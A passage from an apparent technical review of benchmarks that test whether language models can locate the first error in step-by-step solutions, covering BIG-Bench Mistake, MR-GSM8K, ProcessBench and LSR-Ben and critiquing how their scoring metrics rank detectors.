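Most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the true location of the mistake. Whether the procedure helps overall also depends on how accurate the model already is. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled objects task it would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The same figures put the break-even point at about 87%. Above that, the model makes so few mistakes that the procedure would spoil more right answers than it would correct wrong ones.

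Samanta and colleagues call the success of these repairs "perhaps unsurprising", since continuing from a correct beginning takes only the ability to solve problems. They are right that this is a modest form of correction, because the procedure deletes the mistake and the model doesn't need to understand it. But that makes the location more valuable, since the procedure has no other basis for choosing what to delete.

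In their own experiments, it also mattered whether a wrong location was too early or too late. They tested eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on science, mathematics and common-sense questions. Restarting at or before the first error fixed the answer two to four times as often as restarting after it. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a location that is too early or too late, although restarting one step early still removes the error. The reference locations in these experiments came from three other models, which all agreed only 51% of the time, so these locations are much less certain than the human labels in BIG-Bench Mistake.

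### How accurate does a detector have to be?

Tyen and colleagues simulated detectors that gave the correct error location a set share of the time and a wrong location otherwise. For most tasks, the gains from fixing wrong answers outweighed the losses from spoiling right ones once the detector was right about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4's best overall location score was 52.87.

The paper also tests a smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, trained to classify steps as correct or incorrect. For each task, the model was trained on the other four. Its location scores were higher than those of the larger PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five tasks, including 33.57 to 10.98 on Dyck languages and 37.67 to 18.00 on shuffled objects.

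That comparison favors the small model because it uses Unicorn's whole-solution prompt, under which Unicorn marked almost every solution as correct. Compared with Unicorn's best prompt for each task, the small model scores higher on three tasks and lower on two. On logical deduction, it scores 6.00, while Unicorn scores 38.00 when prompted step by step. The small model's scores are all well below 60%, but they suggest that some skill at finding errors carries over between tasks.

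### Do newer models still miss errors they can fix?

Models from 2024 still had much the same weakness. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models flawed math solutions and asked for the first wrong step. On 1,002 school-level solutions, GPT-4o was right 54.5% of the time, and 63.6% when it also had a correct reference solution. On harder competition problems, it was right 39.3% of the time, and 43.7% with a reference solution. Random guessing would score 18.3% on the school-level problems and 9.5% on the competition problems.

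A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to locate the error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse on the school-level set with the reference (30.4%) than without it (45.0%). When the researchers had it correct the flawed solution first, it often left the original error in place and added false steps later to reach the right answer.

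Models can also be worse at catching errors in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench (2025)* found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output that they caught when someone else presented the same errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error made them more likely to correct it, so they had the ability but weren't using it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning (2025)* found that every model it tested had some ability to recover from inserted errors, although all but DeepSeek's R1 still lost meaningful accuracy.

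Asking a model to review its own answers can therefore backfire. In *MatSciBench (2025)*, a set of materials-science problems, five models without extended reasoning worsened 342 answers and improved 233 when they tried to correct themselves. The losses were largest on easy questions, where the first answer was most often right. The break-even point for shuffled objects reflects the same pattern.

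A model's own guess at the location may not help either. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave models hints based on where they had placed the error. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with hints, up from 5 without them. These are old models, and without a comparison to true locations it is unclear whether the hints failed because they were wrong.

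The newest results look quite different. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning (2026)*, GPT-6 Astra located errors in two other models' solutions to graduate-level science questions and problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of 48 of these locations and confirmed 42 (87.5%). It then confirmed 33 of the 42 repairs at the confirmed locations (78.6%).

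The 87.5% leaves out any errors that GPT-6 Astra failed to locate, so it is not comparable to L. Agreeing with a proposed location is also easier than naming the same step independently, and the checker came from the same company. Still, a detector that is right this often would be well above the 60–70% that repairs needed in 2023, at least on other models' mistakes.

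## MR-GSM8K: verdict, step and reason in one score

BIG-Bench Mistake scores each detector's verdicts and locations separately, so readers have to decide which matters more. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two into one score and adds a third part, whether the detector can explain the error. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date. How the score combines its parts still matters, because it can rank a detector that rejects almost everything above one that gives better verdicts.

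### Three questions about each solution

MR-GSM8K takes its problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. Of its 2,999 problems with solutions, 1,418 use the original wording, 222 require a short program instead of written working, and 1,359 are reversed. In one original problem, someone pays $4,000 for five phones at $700 each, and the solver must find the change. In the reversed version, the change is given as $500 and the solver must find the amount paid.

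A small model, MetaMath-7B, wrote the solutions. Of these, 1,428 are sound and 1,571 are flawed. Any solution with a wrong final answer counted as flawed. If the answer was right, annotators read the working to see whether it made sense. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements. On average, solutions have 8.3 steps and the first error comes at step 3.9.

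MR-GSM8K requires a detector to label each solution correct or incorrect and, if it is incorrect, to identify the first wrong step and explain the error. Graders check the explanation only when the label and the step are both right. The share of flawed solutions whose error is correctly explained therefore can't exceed the share whose first wrong step is correctly identified, which can't exceed the share labeled incorrect.

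### How the score is built

For verdicts, Zeng and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well two sets of yes-or-no labels agree. It runs from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of sound solutions passed, TN the number of flawed solutions rejected, FP the number of flawed solutions passed and FN the number of sound solutions rejected. The formula becomes easier to read when the two classes are the same size, as they nearly are in this benchmark. If R is the share of flawed solutions rejected (L + M), then

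MCC = (S + R − 1) / √[1 − (S − R)²].

The numerator of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is balanced verdict accuracy, rescaled so that random and constant verdicts score zero. Zeng and colleagues chose MCC for this property after seeing some mathematics models accept or reject nearly every solution.

The denominator has the opposite effect, because it shrinks as S and R move apart, which raises MCC. Phi3-3.8B, a small Microsoft model, passed 11.3% of sound solutions and rejected 98.5% of flawed ones. Claude 3 Haiku passed 70.4% and rejected 51.7%. Haiku's balanced verdict accuracy is six points higher (61% to 55%), yet their MCCs are almost the same, at 22.5 for Haiku and 20.4 for Phi3 out of 100. Phi3's MCC is this close because its rare approvals were reliable, with about 87% going to sound solutions.

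The full score is a weighted sum:

MR-Score = w₁ · max(0, MCC) + w₂ · ACC_step + w₃ · ACC_reason

ACC_step is the same as L. ACC_reason is the share of flawed solutions for which the detector gives both the right step and the right reason. *MR-GSM8K* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the weights as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and these values reproduce the scores in the final version.

Zeng and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one that separated the models most. This makes differences between models easier to see but does not guarantee a correct ranking. The chosen weights also give sound solutions little influence on the score, since these solutions affect only the MCC, which has a weight of 0.2.

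### A detector that rejects nearly everything

The table gives results for two small open models, prompted without worked examples. The last two rows are calculated here from the published rates.

| | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions passed (S) | 77.3% | 3.2% |
| Flawed solutions rejected (L + M) | 52.3% | 98.3% |
| First error located (L) | 9.8% | 29.1% |
| Error located and explained | 5.1% | 15.0% |
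| MCC (× 100) | 30.4 | 5.1 |
| MR-Score (× 100) | 11.6 | 17.2 |
| Joint balanced accuracy | 43.6% | 16.2% |
| Joint F1 | 17.4% | 5.8% |

Llama3-8B accepted only about 46 of the 1,428 sound solutions. DeepSeek's verdicts are far better, and it leads on MCC, but Llama3 has the higher MR-Score. DeepSeek leads again on both joint metrics.

DeepSeek's MR-Score consists of 6.1 points for verdicts, 2.9 for locations and 2.6 for reasons. Llama3 gets only 1.0 for verdicts, but 8.7 for locations and 7.5 for reasons. Because MR-Score adds the three parts, Llama3's points for locations and reasons make up for its low score on verdicts. Joint F1 doesn't allow this, since with an S of 3.2%, Llama3 would score only 6.2% even if it located every error.

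The order also depends on the weights. If the location and reason weights keep their 3-to-5 ratio, DeepSeek scores higher than Llama3 once the verdict weight exceeds about 0.35. Llama3 would still be slightly ahead if all three weights were equal.

On solutions of 8.3 steps, the best blind guesser from the first section would have a joint F1 of about 13%, so DeepSeek is only slightly better than guessing and Llama3 is worse. However, Llama3 has some skill at locating errors, which isn't reflected in its joint F1. Someone who already knows that a solution is flawed, perhaps because its final answer is wrong, doesn't need a verdict and would do better with Llama3's locations than with DeepSeek's.

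### Can bias earn credit for location?

Zeng and colleagues used MCC for verdicts because they knew a biased detector could distort the score. They thought plain accuracy was enough for locations. They argue that there are many possible steps to choose from, so a strongly biased detector is unlikely to reach high accuracy.

The claim is right about a bias towards particular steps. A detector that rejected every solution and picked steps at random would locate about 12% of the errors, and one that favoured early steps, where errors tend to occur, might do somewhat better. Llama3's 29.1% is well above 12%, so most of it is probably not luck.

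But the argument doesn't account for a bias towards rejecting. A detector can locate an error only in a solution that it rejects, so each extra rejection of a flawed solution gives it another chance to name the right step. Wrongly rejecting a sound solution doesn't lower ACC_step, which covers only flawed solutions, but only the verdict part of the score. Even a detector with DeepSeek's MCC would lose just six points of MR-Score by rejecting everything, and it would regain some of them by guessing some error locations correctly.

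Zeng and colleagues also say they found no model that excelled at verdicts but was poor at locating errors, and they report a correlation of 0.80 between the two abilities. In the results without examples, nearly all of that correlation comes from the models at the extremes. Four models locate fewer than 5% of the errors, while GPT-4-Turbo and OpenAI's two o1 models are far ahead of the rest. Among the nine models in between, the correlation is only 0.05. Nine is a small sample, and removing the extremes always weakens a correlation, but a user choosing among those nine could not have predicted from their verdict scores how well they locate errors. For example, Qwen1.5-72B has an MCC of 42.0 and locates 19.1% of the errors, while GPT-3.5-Turbo has an MCC of 16.2 and locates 30.6%.

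### The same models with worked examples

Zeng and colleagues also ran every model with three worked examples in the prompt, two showing sound solutions and one showing a flawed solution. Most of the general-purpose models then passed many more solutions. In this table, the arrows run from no examples to three, and joint F1 is again calculated from the published rates:

| Model | S (%) | L (%) | MR-Score | Joint F1 (%) |
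|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-3.8B | 11.3 → 62.6 | 32.9 → 26.3 | 22.9 → 21.9 | 16.8 → 37.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 → 40.9 | 29.1 → 23.3 | 17.2 → 17.4 | 5.8 → 29.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3 → 59.7 | 30.6 → 21.0 | 22.6 → 17.9 | 21.3 → 31.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1 → 88.4 | 25.2 → 18.8 | 23.5 → 20.8 | 29.3 → 31.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 → 99.0 | 17.2 → 2.3 | 15.3 → 4.9 | 27.6 → 4.5 |

Llama3-8B went from passing 3% of sound solutions to 41%, and its joint F1 rose fivefold, but its MR-Score rose by only 0.2 points. The verdict part rose by 3.6 points, while the other two parts together fell by 3.4 because the model rejected fewer flawed solutions.

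With examples, Phi3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo improved on joint F1 but got worse on MR-Score. Haiku got worse on both because it started to pass nearly everything. Among nine general-purpose models, excluding the two o1 models and one that scored near zero throughout, the examples lowered MR-Score for five but joint F1 for only two. Zeng and colleagues describe performance with examples as generally worse, which doesn't fit the joint F1 results.

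It is unclear why the examples made models more lenient. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the two-to-one mix of sound and flawed solutions was the cause, so they varied it on three models. Changing the mix affected the verdicts, but those of Phi3 and Llama3-8B shifted in the opposite direction to those of the larger Llama3-70B.

Examples also made some of the mathematics models fail at the task. With three examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went back to solving the problems instead of marking the solutions. It passed 2.4% of the sound solutions and rejected 0.4% of the flawed ones, so it rarely gave a usable verdict. MetaMath-70B, a larger relative of the model that wrote the solutions, did much the same with or without examples. A score near zero on this benchmark may therefore mean that a model can't follow the instructions, rather than that it can't find errors.

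### Right step, wrong reason

A detector can also name the right step by luck or for a bad reason, so MR-GSM8K requires an explanation too. In one example from the paper, a solution to the phone problem subtracts the $4,000 paid from the $3,500 price but still writes the correct change, $500. GPT-4 marks the solution wrong and writes that change can't be negative. It then suggests checking whether the buyer paid too little and working out the shortfall, although the buyer paid $500 more than the price. A grader has to decide whether this explanation counts as the right reason.

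For an earlier set of seven models, people graded the explanations by hand. These are the results for the four that located a substantial number of the 1,573 errors in the version of the benchmark they used:

| Detector | Right step | Right step and reason | Share of right steps with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 | 82% |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-70B | 327 | 99 | 30% |
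| GPT-3.5 | 179 | 73 | 41% |

Claude 2 and the fine-tuned Llama-2 located errors at nearly the same rate, but Claude 2 explained almost twice as many. L alone would not show that difference, and neither would joint F1 if the two models also passed the same share of sound solutions.

Zeng and colleagues had trained the Llama-2 model for this task. They gave GPT-4 correct GSM8K solutions and told it to put a realistic mistake into a randomly chosen step, continue from there, and write an analysis of the error. This produced about 5,000 flawed solutions, to which they added 4,000 correct ones. The trained model rejected 73.5% of the flawed solutions in the benchmark but accepted only 31.7% of the sound ones.

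Luck could explain many of the model's correct locations. The model rejected roughly 1,156 flawed solutions, and picking a random step in each would have found the right one about 140 times. Some of the 228 correct locations without a correct explanation may not be luck, since a model can detect that a step is wrong but describe the problem badly. But a bad description is a fault if the detector's report is meant to help someone fix the solution.

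This is another model that raises its score by rejecting too many solutions. Its MCC is 5.8, against 19.8 for GPT-3.5, but its MR-Score is slightly higher, at 10.5 against 9.7. The reason part of the score doesn't prevent this because, like the location part, it counts only flawed solutions. The model explained 99 errors, while GPT-3.5 explained 73.

Among strong detectors, scoring the reason can change the ranking because one detector explains errors better than another. OpenAI's o1-mini leads o1-preview on MCC (89.0 to 86.6) and on joint F1 (78.4% to 77.4%), but o1-preview has the higher MR-Score (70.7 to 69.2). Most of that lead comes from explanations, since o1-preview explained 65.7% of the errors and o1-mini 62.2%. The gaps are small and the o1 models' answers vary from run to run, so the ranking could easily change.

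### How well GPT-4 graded the reasons

Grading explanations by hand is slow, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-Turbo could do it. The model saw each explanation alongside the annotators' account of the error and judged whether they matched. On 1,668 explanations, all for correctly located errors, it agreed with the human graders 82% of the time:

| Human judgment of the reason | GPT-4-Turbo accepted | GPT-4-Turbo rejected |
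|---|---|---|
| Right (1,042) | 960 | 82 |
| Wrong (626) | 218 | 408 |

When GPT-4-Turbo misjudged a reason, it was usually too lenient. It accepted 35% of the wrong reasons and rejected only 8% of the right ones. Detectors that give many wrong reasons benefit most from this leniency. GPT-4-Turbo's grading raised the count of explained errors by 8% for GPT-4 (from 677 to 732) and by 40% for the fine-tuned Llama-2 (from 99 to 139).

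Zeng and colleagues reply that the final scores hardly change. GPT-4's MR-Score rises from 49.5 to 51.2 and the Llama-2 model's from 10.5 to 11.8, and all seven models keep their ranks. But most of those models were far apart to begin with. Of the four in the table, the Llama-2 model and GPT-3.5 had the closest scores, and automatic grading widened the gap between them from 0.8 points to 2.1, in favor of the detector with the larger share of wrong reasons.

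Lenient grading does not explain the reversal between DeepSeek and Llama3-8B. If reasons earned no points, Llama3-8B would still lead, but only by 9.8 to 9.0.

### Conclusions that rest on the score

Zeng and colleagues argue that model size matters less than people think, since Phi3-3.8B performs about as well as Qwen1.5-72B, which is almost twenty times larger. Their results support this much better when the models are given three examples than when they are given none. With three examples, Phi3's joint F1 is 37.0% and Qwen's is 36.6%. Without examples, their MR-Scores are close (22.9 for Phi3 and 20.9 for Qwen), but Phi3 passed 11.3% of the sound solutions while Qwen passed 83.7%, and Qwen's joint F1 is well ahead, 31.1% to 16.8%.

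Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) similarly conclude in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* that a newer open model, Qwen2.5-32B, rivals GPT-4-Turbo in this kind of reasoning. They tested small models on MR-GSM8K and its successor, with GPT-4o as the grader. In their checks on school mathematics, science and common-sense questions, GPT-4o's grades matched people's about 98% of the time. Those checks covered answers, which are easier to grade than explanations of an error. Their conclusion may well be right, but similar MR-Scores would not show that the two models raise false alarms equally often.

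The successor, *MR-Ben* (2024), tests whether models can locate and explain errors, using 5,975 questions on subjects that include physics, chemistry, logic and coding. The o1 models again did well, far ahead of many other leading models of the time. On MR-GSM8K, both o1 models beat every other model on MCC, MR-Score and joint F1, so their lead there does not depend on the choice of metric.

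## ProcessBench: balancing cleared solutions against located errors

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, scores detectors by joint F1 rather than by a weighted sum like MR-GSM8K's. Many later studies of detectors also report joint F1.

The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and mostly olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. These models break up their text irregularly, which would make step numbers hard to compare, so Qwen2.5-72B divided each solution again into logically complete steps. It also changed the wording in under 0.5% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

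### Scoring a critic and a PRM

A critic model must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Numbering starts at 0, so the right output for Ana's change is 2, and 1, 4 and −1 all score zero. Zheng and colleagues calculate joint F1 for each of the four sources and average the results. GSM8K therefore counts as much as each of the other sources, although it has 400 solutions and they have 1,000 each.

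Some PRMs label each step right or wrong. Others only give each step a score, so the tester has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Suppose a PRM scores Ana's five steps at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

- With a threshold of 0.5, the first low score is at step 3, which is correct.
- With a threshold of 0.75, it is at step 2, so the PRM rejects the solution for the wrong reason.
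- With a threshold of 0.3, the PRM passes the solution.

Raising the threshold can only lower S. It can raise or lower L, because it catches some errors the PRM would have missed but also creates false alarms before the real error.

Two of the PRMs in the original test, both from Skywork, needed a threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest joint F1 on GSM8K and used it for all four sources. GSM8K solutions average about five steps and olympiad solutions about eight or nine, and the threshold was too strict for the longer ones. With a threshold fitted to OlympiadBench, the larger Skywork model's S rose from 31.9% to 48.1% and its L from 17.9% to 18.9%. Its joint F1 rose only from 22.9% to 27.1%, so a badly chosen threshold explains little of its poor result.

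Later studies set the threshold differently. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* keeps it at 0.5, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) picks the value with the highest joint F1 on MATH. Choosing the threshold on GSM8K or MATH also gives the PRM a small advantage on that source, because the threshold is tuned and tested on the same solutions. Small differences between PRM scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one PRM is better than another.

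### What an answer-checker would score

A detector that has the answer key and compares only final answers would pass every solution with the right answer and reject the rest.

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. They also discarded the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but no error that the annotators could find. Every solution that the answer-checker rejects is therefore flawed, and its only mistakes are the flawed solutions that end with the right answer. On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 500 solutions with right answers are flawed, so it gets 1,000 − 259 = 741 verdicts right, or 74.1%. The same calculation works for the other sources:

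| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Solutions with right answers | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| … of which flawed | 7 (3.5%) | 94 (18.8%) | 161 (32.2%) | 259 (51.8%) |
| Plain verdict accuracy | 98.3% | 90.6% | 83.9% | 74.1% |
| Balanced verdict accuracy | 98.3% | 92.1% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Joint F1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Balancing the classes makes the answer-checker look better, because it accepts every sound solution. A score based only on verdicts would therefore be very weak evidence of whether a detector had read the steps, especially on the easier problems. The answer-checker's joint F1 is zero because it never identifies a step as wrong.

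The detectors in the benchmark don't get the answer key, but one that can solve the problem can make its own.

### Errors come early, which helps guessers

A detector that checks only the final answer could also guess the first wrong step without reading any of the steps. Such guesses are right more often than they should be, because many first errors fall in the first few steps.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how often rules that ignore the text find the first error in ProcessBench's flawed solutions:

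| Rule | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a random step | 20.8% | 18.1% | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| Best of first, middle or last step | 19.1% | 22.7% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Best fixed step number | 27.6% | 24.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |

The best fixed step to guess is the second in three of the sources and the third in OlympiadBench. Naagarajan and Streif use the first, middle and last steps for their main comparison, and conclude that a rule based on position gains almost nothing on ProcessBench. Their own results suggest otherwise, since rules that always choose the same step number find 1.3 to 1.7 times as many errors as random guessing.

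This raises the chance level for joint F1. A blind guesser who marks a score-maximizing share of solutions as correct and names a random step in the rest would average about 17% over the four sources. Always naming the best fixed step would raise the average to about 22%. Five of the 25 detectors in the original test scored below 22%.

The answer-checker gains even more. If it always names the best fixed step, and errors fall on that step equally often whether or not the final answer is right, its joint F1 is about 42% on GSM8K, 34% on MATH, 29% on OlympiadBench and 27% on Omni-MATH. The average is 33%, clearly higher than the averages of nine of the 25 detectors. Those nine include Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained to predict how likely each step is to lead to the right answer, which scored 31.5%. A joint F1 of around 30% on ProcessBench is therefore no evidence that a detector checks the reasoning.

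Even small models can beat this by reading the steps. Naagarajan and Streif asked Qwen2.5-7B to find the first wrong step in 200 flawed solutions from each source. It was right on 32% to 52% of them, depending on the source, and beat the best fixed-step guess by at least about nine points on every source.

### The first results

Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs and nineteen critics. These were the main scores in December 2024:

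| Detector | Type | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 87.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 56.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1% |

The best PRM was one that Zheng and colleagues had trained on human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. The other PRMs did much worse, especially on olympiad problems. Zheng and colleagues partly blame training labels like Math-Shepherd's. These labels treat a step as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, but on hard problems flawed steps often lead to the right answer too.

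ProcessBench also calls QwQ, an open reasoning model, competitive with GPT-4o, but it took the majority vote of eight attempts from QwQ and only one attempt from GPT-4o. With one attempt, in which it always chose its most likely next word, QwQ averaged only 49.1%. Choosing words this way may suit reasoning models badly, so 49.1% could underrate QwQ, but its lead over GPT-4o depends on the voting.

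Detectors with similar scores can have opposite faults:

| Detector | Source | S | L | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Omni-MATH | 8.3% | 26.1% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Omni-MATH | 88.0% | 6.9% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | OlympiadBench | 69.9% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | OlympiadBench | 94.1% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | OlympiadBench | 54.6% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
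| Qwen2.5-72B | OlympiadBench | 92.6% | 38.7% | 54.6% |

Llama-3-8B rejects almost every solution and Qwen2.5-Math-7B passes almost every one, yet their joint F1 scores are nearly the same. Llama-3-8B's location accuracy of 26.1% is unimpressive, since a detector that rejected every solution and always named the second step would get about 24%.

The two larger Llama models have identical scores, but Llama-3.1 rejects 30% of the sound solutions and Llama-3.3 only 6%. Llama-3.3 locates almost as many errors, so it would be the better choice for someone who wants few false alarms.

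QwQ beats Qwen2.5-72B on joint F1 although it rejects nearly half of the sound solutions. Qwen2.5-72B scores higher on joint balanced accuracy, with 65.7% to QwQ's 58.0%. Zheng and colleagues correctly note that QwQ's two accuracies are more balanced than other models', but on OlympiadBench this is partly because its S is so low.

### How reliable are the labels?

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but many of the problems were hard even for them. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions, which the detectors didn't get, and told them to check every step anyway.

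Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. They acknowledge that this may have removed some of the hardest problems.

The first three annotators often disagreed, even on the solutions kept in ProcessBench. On Omni-MATH, all three agreed on 80.1% of the sound solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 95.9% and 66.7%. Flawed solutions are harder to agree on because annotators have to choose the same step as well as the same verdict. When the discarded solutions are included, the first three annotators agreed on slightly less than half of all solutions.

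These figures allow a rough estimate of how a single annotator would score. On 26.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, it took five annotators to find three who agreed, so two of the five had given a different answer. On average, an annotator's answer matched the final label for 83% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 94% of the sound ones, which gives a joint F1 of about 88%. The average F1 over the four sources is about 91%.

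This estimate overstates how well the annotators did, because each person's answer helped decide the label and the most disputed solutions were removed. A detector could do better than any one annotator, but once scores reach about 90%, many of the remaining differences may reflect debatable labels more than missed errors.

### Can it still separate strong detectors?

More recent detectors score close to that level, but none in this table beats o1-mini's score from 2024:

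| Detector | Year of result | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 84.6% |
| FARE-20B | 2025 | 84.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 2026 | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2026 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 80.1% |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 75.8% |

The 2025 results come from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which trained FARE-20B on a broad collection of judging tasks. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the three general-purpose 2026 models, and *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained the last detector in the table. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the best current models may well score higher.

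*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores can't reliably tell the top models apart and those models are near the highest achievable score. ProcessBench is close to saturated by this definition. Sampling error alone is about ±1.3 points for a score in the mid-80s, so the four detectors between 83.5% and 84.6% are effectively tied. Changing a model's settings can also shift its score by more than many of the gaps between models. GPT-5.5 scored 72.7% without extended reasoning and 80.1% with it.

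Oddly, o1-mini, a small model from 2024, scores higher than GPT-5. Different prompts and settings could explain this, or newer models may flag gaps that the annotators accepted, which would lower their scores even when the criticism is fair.

Weaker detectors are still easy to tell apart, but small gains among them need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues report that GPRM, which reads the later steps before judging each one, beats strong baselines by 5.4 points on ProcessBench, a figure that measures its lead over R-PRM-7B. Their results also include GenPRM-7B, which scores 74.3%, only 1.5 points behind a model twice its size. Xu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both report 78.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an older but much larger PRM.

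*OPV* scores the same outputs in three ways, which shows where strong detectors still lose points. The first column gives the share of all solutions on which the detector's answer was exactly right, the second also accepts a location one step away, and the third ignores location. All the detectors had the reference answers:

| Detector | Exact step | Within one step | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
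| gpt-oss-120B | 83.3% | 89.2% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 83.2% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| OPV-32B | 80.1% | 87.6% | 96.2% |

*OPV* describes ProcessBench as saturated because verdict scores are high, and suggests that its errors are elementary because older models without extended reasoning made them. The verdict scores do leave little room for improvement, but exact scores are 12 to 16 points lower, and nearly half of that difference comes from locations only one step off.

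OPV-32B has the best verdicts of the four but is the worst at locating the exact error. It leads by only half a point on verdicts and trails gpt-oss-120B by three points on location. Its training may be part of the reason, since the reward heavily penalized a wrong verdict but gave partial credit for a location near the right step.

On harder material, such as advanced mathematical proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that requiring models to give the right reason and location for an error lowered the average score by nine points, and the best model reached only 65.1%.

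### The same rule in science and logic

LSR-Ben applies joint F1 outside mathematics. It has 3,595 solutions in nine areas: physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, which average 13.7 steps, about twice as many as in ProcessBench. A detector that guessed blindly and picked steps at random would therefore score only about 9%.

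Sun and colleagues tested 13 PRMs and 11 general language models. For PRMs that needed a threshold, they set aside 40 solutions in each area to choose it, so they didn't tune on the solutions they scored. These are some of the results, with extended reasoning switched on for the first three models:

| Detector | Type | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Critic | 84.4% | 64.4% |
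| GPT-5.5 | Critic | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Critic | 81.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3% | 37.4% |
| VersaPRM | PRM | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8% | 28.7% |

Every detector scores lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, but the PRMs trained on mathematics drop the most. The best PRM is six points behind the best critic on ProcessBench and 27 points behind on LSR-Ben. VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, scores far below Universal-PRM-7B in mathematics but above it on LSR-Ben. A PRM's high score on ProcessBench is therefore a poor predictor of how well it works in other subjects.

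LSR-Ben also records how detectors fail on flawed solutions. They can object too early, before the first real error, or miss that error, either by passing the whole solution or by naming a later step. These are the results for the four best detectors of each type, with extended reasoning off:

| Detector | Too early | Error missed | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 34.4% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
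| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 20.4% | 58.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 56.7% | 26.7% |
| VersaPRM | 19.6% | 54.4% | 26.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 22.4% | 35.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 40.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 24.3% | 24.4% | 51.3% |

M is at least the share of early objections, so GPT-5.5's M is at least 41.7 points. GPT-5.5 misses the fewest errors of the eight detectors, but it objects to an earlier step more often than it finds the real error.

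Sun and colleagues conclude that PRMs tend to miss errors and that language models tend to flag too many. The first claim is well supported, since all four PRMs miss more errors than any of the language models. The second depends heavily on GPT-5.5. Without it, the language models flag an error too early in 24.2% of flawed solutions on average, compared with 22.7% for the PRMs. Gemini-3.8-flash also passes more of the sound solutions than the best PRM does, averaging 87% over the nine areas compared with 82%.

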